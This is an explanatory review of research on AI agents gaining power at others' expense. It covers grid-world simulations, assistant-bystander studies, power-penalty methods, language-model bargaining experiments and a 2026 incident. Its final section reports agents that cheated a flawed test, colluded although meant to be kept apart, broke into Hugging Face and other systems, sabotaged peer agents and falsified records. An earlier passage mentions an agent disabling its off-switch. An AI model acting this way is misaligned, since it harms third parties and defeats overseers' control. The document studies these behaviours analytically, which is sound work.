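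A far-sighted agent loses little by missing one move but can lose a lot by being stuck for a long time. The upper right of the maze has a dead-end corridor, where the rule lets A keep H inside by standing at the entrance. When A is two steps from the entrance, H has much less POWER in the two cells where A could trap it. A has its highest POWER in exactly these states, which makes the correlation more negative.

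Harris and simonsdsuo could not see this effect at lower discount factors. It appeared fairly abruptly somewhere above 0.9, which surprised them.

To block the corridor, A has to give up its own freedom of movement. Harris told a reader that A prefers to keep its own options open rather than restrict H's, but that it still benefits from being able to trap H. The ability to trap H can therefore raise A's POWER even though A would use it for only some of its possible goals. H's POWER is calculated from what A actually does for each goal, so the fall in H's POWER reflects the cases in which A's policy restricts H.

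The maze results give little support to Harris's idea that far-sighted agents might compete more, which was based on how a single far-sighted agent's POWER is concentrated in a few central places. When the agents can share cells, the correlation is weaker for far-sighted agents than for short-sighted ones, and when they cannot, it is about the same for both. In the maze, foresight makes the conflict worse only when the agents can also block each other.

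### Why A's position affects H

Although the two agents have unrelated goals and can pass through each other, they still affect each other because each reward is assigned to a pair of positions, one for each agent. When A moves by one cell, all the rewards H could collect change at once. Harris and simonsdsuo acknowledge this indirect interaction in a footnote.

If each agent's reward depended only on its own cell, and the agents could share cells, H's POWER would depend only on H's cell and A's only on A's cell. The correlation between the two across all pairs of cells would then be zero. Harris and simonsdsuo found three negative correlations when the agents could share cells, −0.5 on the small grid and −0.54 and −0.32 in the maze. All three therefore come from attaching rewards to joint positions.

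A single step is enough to show how this decision produces a loss for H. Suppose H's goal gives it these rewards for the next step:

| | A stays | A moves |
|---|---|---|
| H stays | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| H moves | 0.5 | 0.8 |

H learned its policy while A was acting at random, so it compares averages. Staying is worth 0.6 on average and moving is worth 0.65, so H moves. If A then stays, H gets 0.5 when it could have had 0.9. If A had been somewhere it could only stay, H would have known that A would stay and taken the 0.9.

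We can now average over all the random rewards that H and A might have, still assuming that H can stay or move.

| A's options | A's POWER | H's POWER with its frozen policy | The most H could get, given what A does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay only | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Stay or move | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.67 |

The second option raises A's POWER and lowers H's, as in Harris's results. A knows what H will do, so it can choose the higher of two random rewards. The number of moves open to H makes no difference to A, as Harris also found.

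But H loses because it cannot tell where A will be, not because A pursues its own goal. A's rewards are unrelated to H's, so its choices are no worse for H than random moves would be. The last column shows that if H responded as well as possible to what A actually does, A's extra option would not make H worse off.

The same calculation roughly reproduces the short-sighted results in the maze. If H has four moves, and A has three in a corridor and four at a junction, H's expected reward at the next step is about 0.67 with A in the corridor and 0.65 with A at the junction. These values are close to the reported POWER of 0.680 and 0.653. Most of H's loss when A reaches the junction therefore seems to come from H's uncertainty about where A will go.

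When the agents are far-sighted, A can instead steer both of them through a long series of joint positions that suits its goal. In the blocked corridor, A also physically removes some of H's moves, so better prediction would not help H once it was trapped. The blocked corridor is the clearest case in the simulations of one agent taking options away from another.

Even so, A's reason for trapping H depends largely on the joint rewards. H's position is half of what determines A's reward, so A gains by controlling it. If A's reward depended only on its own cell, A would benefit from trapping H only when H would otherwise get in its way. Real goals vary in how much they depend on what others do. A company that wants to control a market cares a great deal about what its competitors do, while someone who wants to keep a garden tidy can ignore most other people.

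### What the correlations do not measure

The correlations compare different positions of the two agents. To find out whether A's gain in power harms H, we would want to compare H's situation after the gain with a baseline, such as its situation while A was still moving at random. If training A had raised H's POWER by 0.1 in every state, H would be better off everywhere, but the correlation would be the same.

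The correlation also weights every state equally, including states the agents would rarely reach, and it does not show how large the effects are. The two maze states with H in the same cell are closer to the comparison we need. When A moves from the corridor to the junction, H's POWER falls by 0.027, or about 4 per cent.

A correlation over all states can also hide conflict in some of them. Harris gives the example of two friends playing Minecraft, a video game in which players mine materials and build with them. Because the friends can build together, each may benefit overall when the other has more options. But if one mines a block of gold, the other can't mine it.

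The negative correlation also doesn't show that the agents are trying to weaken each other. Harris writes that agents with unrelated goals will, in expectation, compete. H's POWER is higher in states where A has few options, but H learned its policy to collect rewards and never responds to A's plans. A also maximises its own rewards, and it restricts H only when that helps it do so.

### A human who never adapts

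H's frozen policy probably makes A look more harmful than it would be to a person who could learn. If H had practised in the maze with an AI system that blocked corridors, H might have stayed out of the dead end or left before A arrived. The frozen policy is a better model of an attack that people do not expect and have no time to respond to.

Harris makes a similar distinction in his replies to readers. He considers the model useful "in the limit case", where an AI system learns far faster than people, but much less useful for the period before that. He agreed with a reader that such a gap seems likely in the long run, because people cannot easily modify their own brains, but may not exist in the short term. He also said that the model is of little use for analyzing a game of chess between players of similar ability.

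Another reader asked about two agents that want to build exactly the same house but know little about each other's thinking. Each might worry that the house would be built badly without it, and so gather resources to protect itself and eventually fight the other. Harris replied that the model could not fully answer the question, because A has perfect information about the relevant parts of H's policy and H never considers that A might exist. The perfect correlation between agents with identical goals therefore doesn't show that shared goals would prevent conflict when the agents don't know or trust each other.

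The model also leaves out some ways in which A's gain could help H. The agents cannot produce anything, trade or make agreements, so H cannot gain from A's growth through trade the way B often did in the economic models.

### Limits acknowledged by the researchers, and later work

Harris and simonsdsuo describe their results as existence proofs, based on anecdotal examples rather than a systematic investigation. They ran hundreds of experiments and reported only a handful in detail. They believe misalignment by default is fairly robust but say they could be wrong. They think finding settings where it does not occur would be more useful, because these might suggest how to prevent it.

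The results also depend on how A behaves while H is learning. In all the reported experiments with two agents, A moves at random during this stage. In early tests, Harris and simonsdsuo found that H was usually less able to withstand A's later optimisation if A had followed a fixed, predictable policy instead. H had presumably come to rely on behaviour that A then changed. Harris and simonsdsuo didn't publish the data from these tests, and they suggest studying the effect systematically.

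The distribution of rewards may also matter. Harris and simonsdsuo drew every reward from a uniform distribution between 0 and 1, but they note that real-world rewards are often sparse, with a few very large ones. Two agents with unrelated goals might then rarely care about the same states. But if the few valuable states were valuable to almost everyone, the agents might compete more. The posts do not test either possibility.

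Harris released the code as POWERplay, a free set of tools for calculating POWER, so that others could reproduce the figures and try different grids, policies and goals. The index page for the series, *Experiments in instrumental convergence*, lists the three posts and the code release but no later instalment. As of October 2026, no other group appears to have published a replication, and no later study appears to have used POWERplay. A useful first test would make each agent's reward depend only on its own cell, let H learn again after A's policy changes, and compare H's POWER in each state before and after A begins to pursue its goal.

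## Simulations in which an assistant serves one person and affects another

In Harris's simulations, the powerful agent pursued its own goal. Many AI systems instead work for someone, and helping that person can hinder others. For example, an assistant that keeps reserving scarce meeting rooms for a manager makes it harder for the rest of the team to meet. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) give this example in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* and simulate such situations with a user, an assistant that helps the user, and a bystander whom the assistant has no instructions to help or harm. The bystander may lose power as the user gains it.

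### Empowerment and the bystander's loss

Yang and colleagues measure power as empowerment, the mutual information between an agent's actions and its future states. This is the amount that knowing the actions tells us about where the agent will end up:

E = I(the agent's actions over the next H steps; the state after H steps)

Suppose a person on a grid picks one of four directions at random. If every direction is open, the four actions lead to four different cells, and the person's empowerment one step ahead is 2 bits. If boxes block two directions, the person stays put half the time, and empowerment falls to 1.5 bits. If boxes block all four, the person stays put whatever they choose, and empowerment is 0.

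Researchers originally defined empowerment as the highest value that any way of choosing actions could give. Yang and colleagues use the value for one particular way of choosing, which they call effective empowerment. They add it up over all the steps of an episode, with later steps discounted, and compare two assistants:

bystander's loss = the bystander's total with a reference assistant − its total with the trained assistant

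If the result is above zero, the trained assistant has disempowered the bystander. The baseline is usually an assistant that acts at random. A random assistant also sometimes pushes boxes into people's way, so the measured loss may be smaller than the loss relative to having no assistant.

Empowerment has a practical advantage over attainable utility because it can be measured without knowing what the user or the bystander wants. But someone can have no empowerment and still achieve her goal, as when a driver ignores everything a passenger says and takes her exactly where she hoped to go. Turner and colleagues also object that empowerment depends too much on how the researcher encodes the available actions. If the person on the open grid had two buttons for "left" and pressed all five buttons equally often, effective empowerment would fall from 2 bits to about 1.92, though the person could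 still go everywhere. A bystander whose empowerment falls therefore controls less of what happens, but may still get just as much of what it wants.

### A theorem about harmful choices

Theorem 4.3 in Yang and colleagues' paper gives a condition under which the bystander loses overall. It concerns choices that raise the user's empowerment and lower the bystander's by at least some fixed amount. The trained assistant may make more of these choices than the reference assistant would make in the same states. The bystander loses if

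excess harmful choices × least cost of each > most the bystander gains from everything else

Suppose the trained assistant makes 5 excess harmful choices, and the bystander loses at least 0.2 bits from each and gains at most 0.6 bits from all the assistant's other choices combined. The bystander loses at least 1 bit from the harmful choices, so it ends up at least 0.4 bits worse off.

The theorem adds up harm that someone has already measured. To learn that a choice takes 0.2 bits from the bystander, we have to work out how it affects the bystander, and by then we could compare the two totals directly. The theorem doesn't identify which situations contain harmful choices or predict whether training will favour them. It also doesn't derive the bystander's loss from the user's gain. The choices it counts help the user by definition, but equally harmful choices that did nothing for the user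 would reduce the bystander's total just as much.

Adding up the costs of successive choices can count one lasting harm several times, because Yang and colleagues define the cost of a choice over the whole rest of the episode. Suppose the assistant leaves a box in a corridor for the last three steps of an episode, whereas the reference assistant would have cleared it at once, and the bystander loses 0.1 bits per step as a result. Ignoring discounting, the cost is 0.3 bits at the first of these steps, 0.2 at the second and 0.1 at the third. These add up to 0.6 bits, twice what the bystander loses. The theorem's conclusion is guaranteed only if the costs and gains don't overlap.

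### Assistants on small grids

Yang and colleagues built Disempower-Grid, a set of small grid worlds with walls and movable boxes, to test whether training leads an assistant to make harmful choices. The user and the bystander each plan a route to a goal cell and receive a reward of 1 for reaching it, after which a new goal usually appears elsewhere. Neither one's reward depends on the other's. The assistant learns by trial and error over 250 rounds of training, in episodes of 50 steps, while the user and the bystander use fixed planning methods.

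The first version of the paper compared four kinds of assistant on grids that Yang and colleagues had designed by hand.

| Assistant | What it can do | Can it block people with its own body? |
|---|---|---|
| Push only | Push a box next to it | Yes |
| Push and pull | Push or pull a box next to it | Yes |
| Move any | Move any box on the grid by one cell | No |
| Move any and freeze | The same, and freeze the bystander for four steps | No |

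All four disempowered the bystander on these grids. Yang and colleagues acknowledged that this doesn't happen in every layout. Their grids had a hallway that only one agent could pass through at a time, and the user started trapped in a corner.

A later experiment used 400 random layouts on five-by-five grids, again with four levels of capability, and compared two objectives. Under one, the assistant sees no one's goal and is rewarded for the user's empowerment. Under the other, it sees the user's goal and is rewarded for making the user more likely to reach it. The bystander lost empowerment in 27 to 96 per cent of layouts, depending on the level of capability and the objective.

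### How the bystander loses

The bystander can lose control in four ways. In the simplest, the assistant or a box occupies the cell the bystander is trying to reach. The assistant can also create a bottleneck by moving a box into an open passage. It can leave the bystander trapped behind a box that the assistant has no reason to move again. If it has the ability, it can also freeze the bystander.

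On one of the hand-designed grids, an assistant that could push and pull freed the user by pushing a box to the right, which shut the bystander in the hallway. It could have helped the user just as much by stepping aside and leaving the box alone. It could also have pulled the box back afterwards, but never did. The bystander was shut in because the assistant's objective gave it no reason to prefer the harmless option, much as the owner of the wood stove went cold in Piccione's comment on the jungle model.

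Freezing disables the bystander more directly. The assistant received no reward for doing this, yet it froze the bystander more and more often as training went on, and the user's empowerment rose along with the freezing. A likely reason is that a moving bystander makes the results of the user's actions less certain. Suppose the user can stay put or step right. The user has 1 bit of empowerment if the path is clear, but only about 0.3 bits if a wandering bystander blocks it half the time. The assistant can restore the full bit by freezing the bystander somewhere out of the way.

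These are conflicts over space, because the user and the bystander have independent rewards. In another trial, Yang and colleagues kept the walls, boxes and starting positions of one grid and varied only the goals and the keys that agents needed to enter them. The bystander lost empowerment in 106 of 110 variations. In the other four, the goal was in the hallway, where it kept the assistant from pushing the box across.

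### Why a more capable assistant can do less harm

Greater capability did not always lead to more disempowerment. An assistant that could only push boxes helped the user less than one that could also pull them, but on the hand-designed grids it disempowered the bystander about as much. A pushed box may end up against a wall, where a push-only assistant can't retrieve it. New abilities give an assistant more ways to harm the bystander and more ways to help the user without causing that harm.

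This also suggests why the objective mattered most when capability was high. If an assistant can free the user only by pushing a box into the hallway, any objective that favours the user will lead it to do that. If it can also move the box to an empty corner, or leave it there and freeze the bystander, what happens to the bystander depends on which option scores highest under the objective. Yang and colleagues take their results to mean that, with the right objective, a more capable assistant could help the user while doing less unintended harm.

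### What the rates measure

Yang and colleagues count a layout as disempowering if the bystander's measured loss is above zero, however small the loss is. Their measurements come from random trial runs, so they contain noise. If training made no difference to the bystander, the measured loss would still be above zero in about half of the layouts by chance.

A rate of 96 per cent is far too high to be noise of this kind. A rate of 27 per cent is well below half, which suggests that in most of those layouts the trained assistant left the bystander at least as much control as the random one did. Treating both rates as evidence of a general tendency to disempower would be a mistake. The rates also don't show how much control the bystander lost, since a tiny loss counts the same as being completely trapped.

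The layout generator probably makes harm to the bystander more likely. It places boxes around the user's starting position so that the user is easy to trap, and keeps the remaining boxes away from the bystander's shortest path. It also discards any layout in which the bystander can't reach its goal. The user therefore starts out needing help, while the bystander has a clear route that the assistant can obstruct. A generator that trapped both might produce more layouts in which moving a box also helps the bystander.

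The method of estimating empowerment can also affect the measured loss. For each possible first action, the computer has the agent take that action, moves everyone at random for the remaining steps, and records where the agent ends up. The formal definition instead uses the agent's whole sequence of actions and assumes that the assistant follows its learned policy. The estimate therefore captures the effect of a box that the assistant has already left in a corridor, but it can miss the effect of an assistant that would step in front of the bystander whichever way the bystander went. This may understate the loss. But the bystander never adapts to the assistant, which may make the loss look larger, as in Harris's simulations.

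### Giving weight to the bystander

One possible remedy is to reward the assistant for the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. Yang and colleagues tried this joint objective on the 106 variations in which the original assistant had disempowered the bystander. They report that the bystander's empowerment rose in 52 per cent of them and did not change significantly in the other 48 per cent. The bystander collected more reward than with the original assistant, and the user collected less.

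The appendix to the first version gives slightly different counts, with the bystander gaining empowerment in 51 of the 106 variations (48 per cent) and remaining disempowered in 55 (52 per cent). The main text may have swapped the two percentages. Compared with a random assistant, the bystander had only about 2 per cent more empowerment in the first group and 0.6 per cent less in the second, a difference that was not statistically significant. The joint objective was clearly better for the bystander than the original one, but it is less clear whether it was better than a random assistant in most layouts.

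The joint objective does not rule out harm to the bystander. If a choice gives the user 0.5 bits and takes 0.3 from the bystander, the sum rises by 0.2, so the assistant will make it. Yang and colleagues add that the assistant would have to know what actions each bystander can take, which may be unrealistic when there are many bystanders. They leave open whether an assistant should accept a worse result for its user to protect someone else.

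Protecting others can require a much smaller sacrifice than this. In *Be Considerate*, Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021) trained an agent in a grid world where two agents each need the same key to make a box. The first agent maximises its own reward plus a weight w times the other agent's reward.

| Weight on the other agent (w) | What the first agent does | Its reward | The other agent's reward |
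|---|---|---|---|
| Less than 1/90 | Leaves with the key | −24 | −123 |
| Between 1/90 and 1 | Returns the key on its way out | −25 | −33 |
| More than 1 | Lets the other agent use the key first | −33 | −25 |

Keeping the key leaves the first agent 1 point better off and the other agent 90 points worse off. If the first agent gives the other agent's points a weight of w, it will return the key when 90w is greater than 1, so even slight concern for the other agent is enough. Indifference can therefore do others great harm even when the selfish choice gains almost nothing. Letting the other agent go first requires a weight above 1, because the first agent loses 8 points and the other agent gains 8.

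An agent that cares about one person can still harm another. In a second example, three agents want to reach an exit, and the shortest path runs through a garden that belongs to one of them. If the first agent cares a little about the owner, it walks around the garden. If it cares a great deal, it gives up 50 points to build a fence, which forces the third agent to take the longer path too.

This method needs an estimate of what others value and how well they will do from each state, and Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues leave open how to obtain one. Different people's rewards may also be on different scales, so a weight of 1 need not mean equal concern. A designer who chose a negative weight would get an agent that tried to harm the other agent.

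### Penalising changes in the agent's own abilities

Limiting an agent's power might protect other people without requiring any knowledge of what they want. Attainable utility preservation, the method that Turner and colleagues tested with randomly generated goals, penalises an agent for changing how well it could achieve a set of auxiliary goals. These are goals the agent isn't pursuing but could pursue later. The agent's reward for an action becomes

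reward for the task − λ × (sum of the changes in attainable utility, ignoring signs) / (sum of the attainable utilities if it does nothing)

The changes are relative to doing nothing at that step, and λ (lambda) sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the agent could attain 5, 3 and 2 on three auxiliary goals if it did nothing, and 2, 3 and 1 if it broke a machine. The changes add up to 4 and the original values to 10, so with λ at 0.67, the value Turner and colleagues mostly used, the penalty is 0.67 × 4/10, or about 0.27. The agent will break the machine only if this helps its task by more than the penalty.

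If the agent instead acquired a tool that raised the three values to 8, 4 and 2, the changes would again add up to 4 and the penalty would be the same. Turner and colleagues penalise gains as well as losses because an agent that escapes being switched off can achieve its auxiliary goals better than if it had done nothing, so a penalty on losses alone would not discourage it from escaping. In their tests, an agent penalised only for losses did disable its off-switch, while the full version of the method passed that test and four others.

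In one test, the agent had to reach a goal in a corridor where a human paced back and forth, and bumping into the human removed them from the grid. An ordinary learning agent took the direct route and bumped into the human, but the agent with the penalty did not. Its auxiliary goals assigned random rewards to whole states of the grid, including the human's position. Without the human, the agent could no longer bring about many of those states, so removing the human reduced its own attainable utility. The penalty protected the human because of how Turner and colleagues defined these goals, and it included no estimate of what the human could attain.

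Whether the penalty protects other people therefore depends on whether their abilities change along with the agent's. Invented cases show how it can fail to protect them if the agent's auxiliary goals concern only what the agent itself can do.

| What A does | A's attainable utility | B's attainable utility | Does the penalty discourage it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaks a machine that both use | Falls | Falls | Yes |
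| Takes tools that B needs | Rises | Falls | Yes |
| Removes a ramp that only B needs | No change | Falls | No |
| Opens a gate that both can use | Rises | Rises | Yes |

The method works in the first two cases. It misses the removal of the ramp because A can use the stairs, and it discourages A from opening the gate even though opening it would help B. Both failures illustrate Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues' criticism that methods of this kind account only for the agent's own future abilities. Adding B's access to the building to the auxiliary goals would protect the ramp, but the designer would need to know something about B.

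The method was originally meant to let designers correct an agent later, a narrower purpose than protecting everyone. In *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner (2022) explains the hope that an agent that stays able to achieve random goals will also stay able to achieve the right one, so that correction remains possible. He says he has no approach that reliably prevents AI agents from seeking power. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) adds that the original method offers no principled way to choose λ and guarantees no limit on how often the agent will do something undesirable.

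### Reducing other agents' power over oneself

Limits can also apply to the power that agents have over one another. Li and Dennis (2023), in *The Benefits of Power Regularization in Cooperative Reinforcement Learning*, define agent A's power over agent B as the damage A could do with a single hostile action:

A's power over B = B's expected return if everyone follows their policies − B's expected return if A now takes the action that is worst for B

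After the hostile action, all agents return to their policies, so the definition compares what A actually does with the worst it could do for one step. Each agent maximises its task reward minus λ times the power that others have over it. Li and Dennis call this power regularisation and prove that an equilibrium always exists in which every agent makes this trade-off as well as it can.

In one small game, B can choose a safe option worth 2 or a risky option worth 3, which the other player can spoil, leaving B with 0. The risky option gives the other player a power of 3 over B. B weights this power by λ and subtracts it, so the risky option is worth 3 − 3λ to B. When λ is above 1/3, B prefers the safe option, which protects B by making it less dependent on the other player without reducing the other player's abilities.

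Li and Dennis tested the idea in a cooking game. One cook can reach only onions and the other only tomatoes, and each soup needs three of the same ingredient. They share a pot in the middle, and each has a private pot further away. The cooks make the most soup, 9 per episode, if one uses the shared pot and the other uses a private one. But the cook at the private pot could then ruin a soup by dropping the wrong ingredient into the shared pot. If both use their private pots, they make 8 soups and neither can interfere with the other.

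| Training method | Task reward | Power over the first cook | Power over the second cook |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 104.9 | 217 | 204 |
| Occasional hostile actions during training | 94.2 | 118 | 71 |
| A penalty for power at every step | 94.4 | 86 | 77 |

These figures are averages over five runs with λ at 0.25. The penalty reduced each cook's power over the other by about 60 per cent and the task reward by about 10 per cent.

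In a more dangerous version, mixing the ingredients caused an explosion with a penalty of 100,000 points. Cooks trained only on the task had an average power over each other of about 140,000 to 240,000, although this varied greatly from run to run. When training also penalised power, with λ at 0.0001, the averages fell below 140, and the cooks again lost about 10 per cent of the task reward. Training with occasional hostile actions did not reliably remove the danger, because at such a low λ these actions were too rare for the cooks to learn much from them.

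The cooks shared a reward, so these experiments show how teammates can guard against one another's mistakes or a sudden change of aims. Li and Dennis did not test agents with different goals. The cooks also needed their private pots to protect themselves with little loss. The bystander in Yang and colleagues' hallway has no second way out, so it could not reduce its dependence on the assistant.

The definition of power can also miss harm that has already happened. Li and Dennis give an example in which every action available to one player harms the other by about the same large amount. By their definition the first player has no power, because it cannot make things any worse. An assistant that had sealed the bystander in behind a box might have almost no power over it by this measure, since no single further action would leave the bystander much worse off.

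## Trained language models: bargaining experiments and real incidents

The agents in the simulations pursued goals that researchers had written as formulas, in worlds with at most a few dozen cells. Language models learn from large amounts of text and then from further training, and nobody specifies their goals exactly. Developers turn them into agents by letting them exchange messages and operate software on their own. Such agents now bargain over ordinary goods, and in 2026 some broke into another company's computers.

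The MACHIAVELLI benchmark (2023), a set of text adventure games, was an early attempt to measure how such agents treat others. It scored power-seeking and harm to others separately, so it could show that an agent did both but not that one led to the other. More recent bargaining experiments come closer to a causal test, because researchers can give one side a better model and measure the effect on the other side's price.

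### Bargaining when one side has a better model

Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, had pairs of language models bargain over the prices of 50 products (electronic devices, vehicles and real estate). The seller's agent knew the retail price and the wholesale cost, while the buyer's agent knew the retail price and its user's budget. The two agents had up to 30 rounds to agree on a price. Each of nine models played both roles against every model, including itself.

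For part of the analysis, Zhu and colleagues treated DeepSeek-R1 as the strong model and three others as weak. They compared 39 negotiations that ended in a deal whichever of these four models took part, always against an opponent using DeepSeek-R1. Compared with those using DeepSeek-R1, buyers with a weak model paid 1 to 2 per cent more and sellers with a weak model received 7 to 14 per cent less.

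These figures show how much users lose when their own agent is worse. To measure how much B loses from A's gain, we have to improve A's agent while keeping B's the same. We can make this comparison using the study's average prices for negotiations in which B always uses DeepSeek-R1.

| Model that A replaces with DeepSeek-R1 | If A is the seller, B pays | If A is the buyer, B receives |
|---|---|---|
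| GPT-3.5 | 16.5% more | 2.0% less |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.2% more | 2.2% less |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 7.4% more | 1.1% less |

B loses in all six cases, but much more when the seller improves. The same pattern holds when B's own agent is weak. With GPT-3.5 as the buyer, changing the seller's model moved the buyer's average discount by up to 14.9 percentage points, compared with only 2.6 points when GPT-3.5 was the seller and the buyer's model changed. The dollar averages in the table come to more than $1 million per deal, so they mostly reflect property prices and should not be taken as typical of everyday shopping.

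A small change in price can also mean a large change in profit. Suppose a product costs the seller $80 and sells for $100. If a weaker agent sells it for $86, the price is 14 per cent lower, but the seller's profit falls from $20 to $6.

The negotiation that Zhu and colleagues call a zero-sum game is zero-sum only over the price, once the two sides have decided to trade. If they fail to agree, both miss the gains from exchange. GPT-4o-mini had the highest profit rate of any seller but completed few deals, so several others made more total profit. The comparison of 39 completed deals leaves out the gains lost when negotiations fail.

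In the economic models, B could refuse any trade that left it worse off than no trade. People who delegate their bargaining have this protection only if their agents refuse bad deals. Qwen2.5-7B exceeded the buyer's budget in nearly 12 per cent of cases and sold below cost in nearly 8 per cent. For DeepSeek-R1, the rates were 1.7 and 0.5 per cent. The rates would probably be lower in ordinary shopping, because Zhu and colleagues included budgets below the seller's cost, for which the right outcome was no deal.

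Some of these losses came from the weak agent's own mistakes, which the other side could exploit. Several buyers' agents revealed a large budget when the seller asked, although their instructions were to reveal it only if necessary. The seller then raised its offer to match the budget, sometimes above the retail price, and the buyer accepted.

Buyers with more money also bargained less hard. Average discounts differed by nearly 9 percentage points between the budgets with the largest and smallest discounts, because agents with ample funds tended to accept the first offer they could afford. An increase in B's resources could therefore lead it to pay a higher price, even though the seller was no more capable than before.

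### A marketplace for employees' belongings

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a market that the AI company ran for 69 of its employees in December 2025. Anthropic's language model, Claude, interviewed each employee about what they wanted to buy and sell. Agents then traded for them, each with $100 to spend and no further contact with the person it represented.

Anthropic ran four copies of the market at the same time. In two of them, everyone's agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most capable model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest. The agents in one all-Opus market made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total. The employees exchanged goods only according to that market's results, so nobody lost actual money by having the weaker model.

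Across the four markets, 161 items sold at least twice, which let Anthropic compare prices for the same item. On average, an Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. These differences are considerable given the median price of $12. In one case, a person's agent sold a broken folding bicycle to the same buyer for $65 when it used Opus and $38 when it used Haiku.

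On these averages, a buyer pays $2.68 more when the seller moves from Haiku to Opus. If the buyer then moves to Opus too, and the two effects add up, the price ends only 23 cents above where it started, so almost all of the buyer's loss comes from the gap between the agents. With DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-3.5, by contrast, a buyer's upgrade recovered only a small part of what a seller's upgrade had cost.

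Opus users also completed about two more deals than Haiku users. Anthropic's figures don't show whether the extra deals left anyone else worse off. An agent that finds a willing buyer for an unwanted chair benefits both buyer and seller, but one that reaches a buyer before another seller does may take that seller's sale.

Whether Haiku users lost depends on the baseline. They got worse prices and fewer deals than they would have with Opus, but they probably gained compared with having no market, since their agents could find trades that they would not have arranged themselves. Participants were broadly satisfied, and 46 per cent said they would pay for such a service. However, the participants were volunteers who worked for the company that made the agents.

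The disadvantage was also hard to notice. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides, participants rated deals made by Opus 4.05 on average and deals made by Haiku 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred their results with Haiku. A split at least this uneven would occur about a third of the time if the model made no difference to their preferences.

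Both experiments record the payoff each side attained, which can be less than its attainable utility. When DeepSeek-R1 was the seller, GPT-3.5 got an average discount of 3.0 per cent as buyer, and DeepSeek-R1 got 6.1 per cent as buyer. A discount of at least 6.1 per cent was therefore attainable against that seller, and a better bargainer might have got more. A good price also matters only if the person wants the item. One agent in Anthropic's market bought its user a snowboard identical to one he already owned.

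### What the agents wanted from Hugging Face

Every item in these experiments had an owner who had agreed to sell it, but in July 2026, agents run by the AI company OpenAI gained access to systems without the owners' consent. The agents' main target was Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers.

OpenAI was using a set of tasks called ExploitGym to test how well its models could find and exploit software weaknesses. It had reduced the models' usual safeguards to measure their full abilities. According to OpenAI's August 2026 technical report, an internal research model trained to be highly persistent drove most of the attack, and agents using GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

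The best account of the agents' aims is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, sent two staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to OpenAI for a total of six days. They found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart were exchanging messages, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

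Many of these agents had tasks that were impossible because of errors in the test, and they began looking for a way to pass anyway. They soon worked out the answers the test required, but they expected the automated scorer to check how they had reached those answers. They turned to Hugging Face mainly for information about how the scorer worked. Greenblatt (2026), the researcher from Redwood, describes the attack as an offshoot of this effort to cheat.

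Fortune (2026) had reported a simpler motive in July, that the agents were looking for answers to the test. It quoted a Hugging Face employee who said the agent "wasn't trying to break things." METR later gave a different account of what the agents were looking for, but agreed that damaging Hugging Face was not their purpose. Infosecurity Magazine's *You Are Not the Target of AI Agents* likewise describes Hugging Face as a shortcut rather than the final target.

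The agents turned out not to need the information. METR's understanding is that OpenAI had never put in place the check they feared, so the answers they already had would have passed. They also found nothing at Hugging Face that let them deceive the scorer. Hugging Face's loss therefore brought the agents no benefit, whereas the selfish agent in the grid world with the shared key gained one point by making the other agent lose 90.

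METR found that agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their assigned tasks. They joined because they expected the group's research to be useful and were generally inclined to help their peers. Of the 533 agents that had been using the message board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90 per cent took part.

Within the group, one agent's gain usually helped the others, because every agent could use the information posted on the board. METR judged that the agents reached several milestones together that they could not have reached alone. But this progress harmed some agents. Agents acting as recruiters approached others that were running out of resources and persuaded them to carry out experiments likely to ruin the recruited agents' own tasks. Some of the recruited agents crashed or broke their runs.

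METR's conclusions have limits. The investigators relied heavily on AI systems to search around 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning, most of them extremely long. The agents had falsified entries in about 7 per cent of the records, though only on a small scale. METR did not assess how much damage Hugging Face suffered, so the evidence on that comes from the two companies involved.

### What the affected parties lost

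According to OpenAI, agents ran their own commands on 41 of the servers that process Hugging Face's datasets between 11 and 13 July. They copied four private code repositories and obtained credentials for internal services. They also copied some private data and put parts of it in public repositories.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026) reports no evidence of tampering with the public models and datasets that its users rely on. Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the company, later told an audience in Helsinki that the agents had stolen no critical data, according to ETN's *Hugging Face joutui torjumaan tekoälyhyökkäystä avoimella kielimallilla*. The company still had to rebuild the compromised machines, replace credentials and bring in outside specialists. It also advised users to replace their access tokens.

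Hugging Face kept its code and data, since copying a file does not remove it. It lost secrecy and sole control over its systems, and then it lost time. Much of the lost time resulted from what the agents could have done, because Hugging Face could not trust its machines until it had checked or rebuilt them. It would have had to do this work even if the agents had changed nothing, so the worsening of its worst-case outcome led to an actual loss of time.

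Hugging Face first tried to analyse the records of the intrusion with commercial AI models, but the providers' safety filters blocked its requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. It then used GLM-5.2, a model it could run on its own computers, and worked through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours rather than the days it would usually take. The filters limited Hugging Face's options, while the attacking agents were running with reduced safeguards.

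Hugging Face's disclosure does not estimate the cost of the damage. The company's chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing power, but he wanted it for research on new defences. He also asked for complete records of what the agents had done. OpenAI had not publicly agreed to either request when Jacobs reported on them in *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack*.

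OpenAI's report also describes what happened to other parties.

| Affected party | What the agents gained | What the party lost |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 26 June to 7 July | Administrator access to a service that supplies software to agents | The service, after heavy activity made it unavailable, and about two days of cyber testing |
| OpenAI, from 19 July | Administrator access to part of its research systems | Use of a family of research models, and staff time for rebuilding |
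| A customer of the cloud company Modal | Control of a computing environment the customer had rented | Sole control of that environment |
| A user of another, unnamed service | Use of the user's account for storage | Sole control of the account, with no further damage found |

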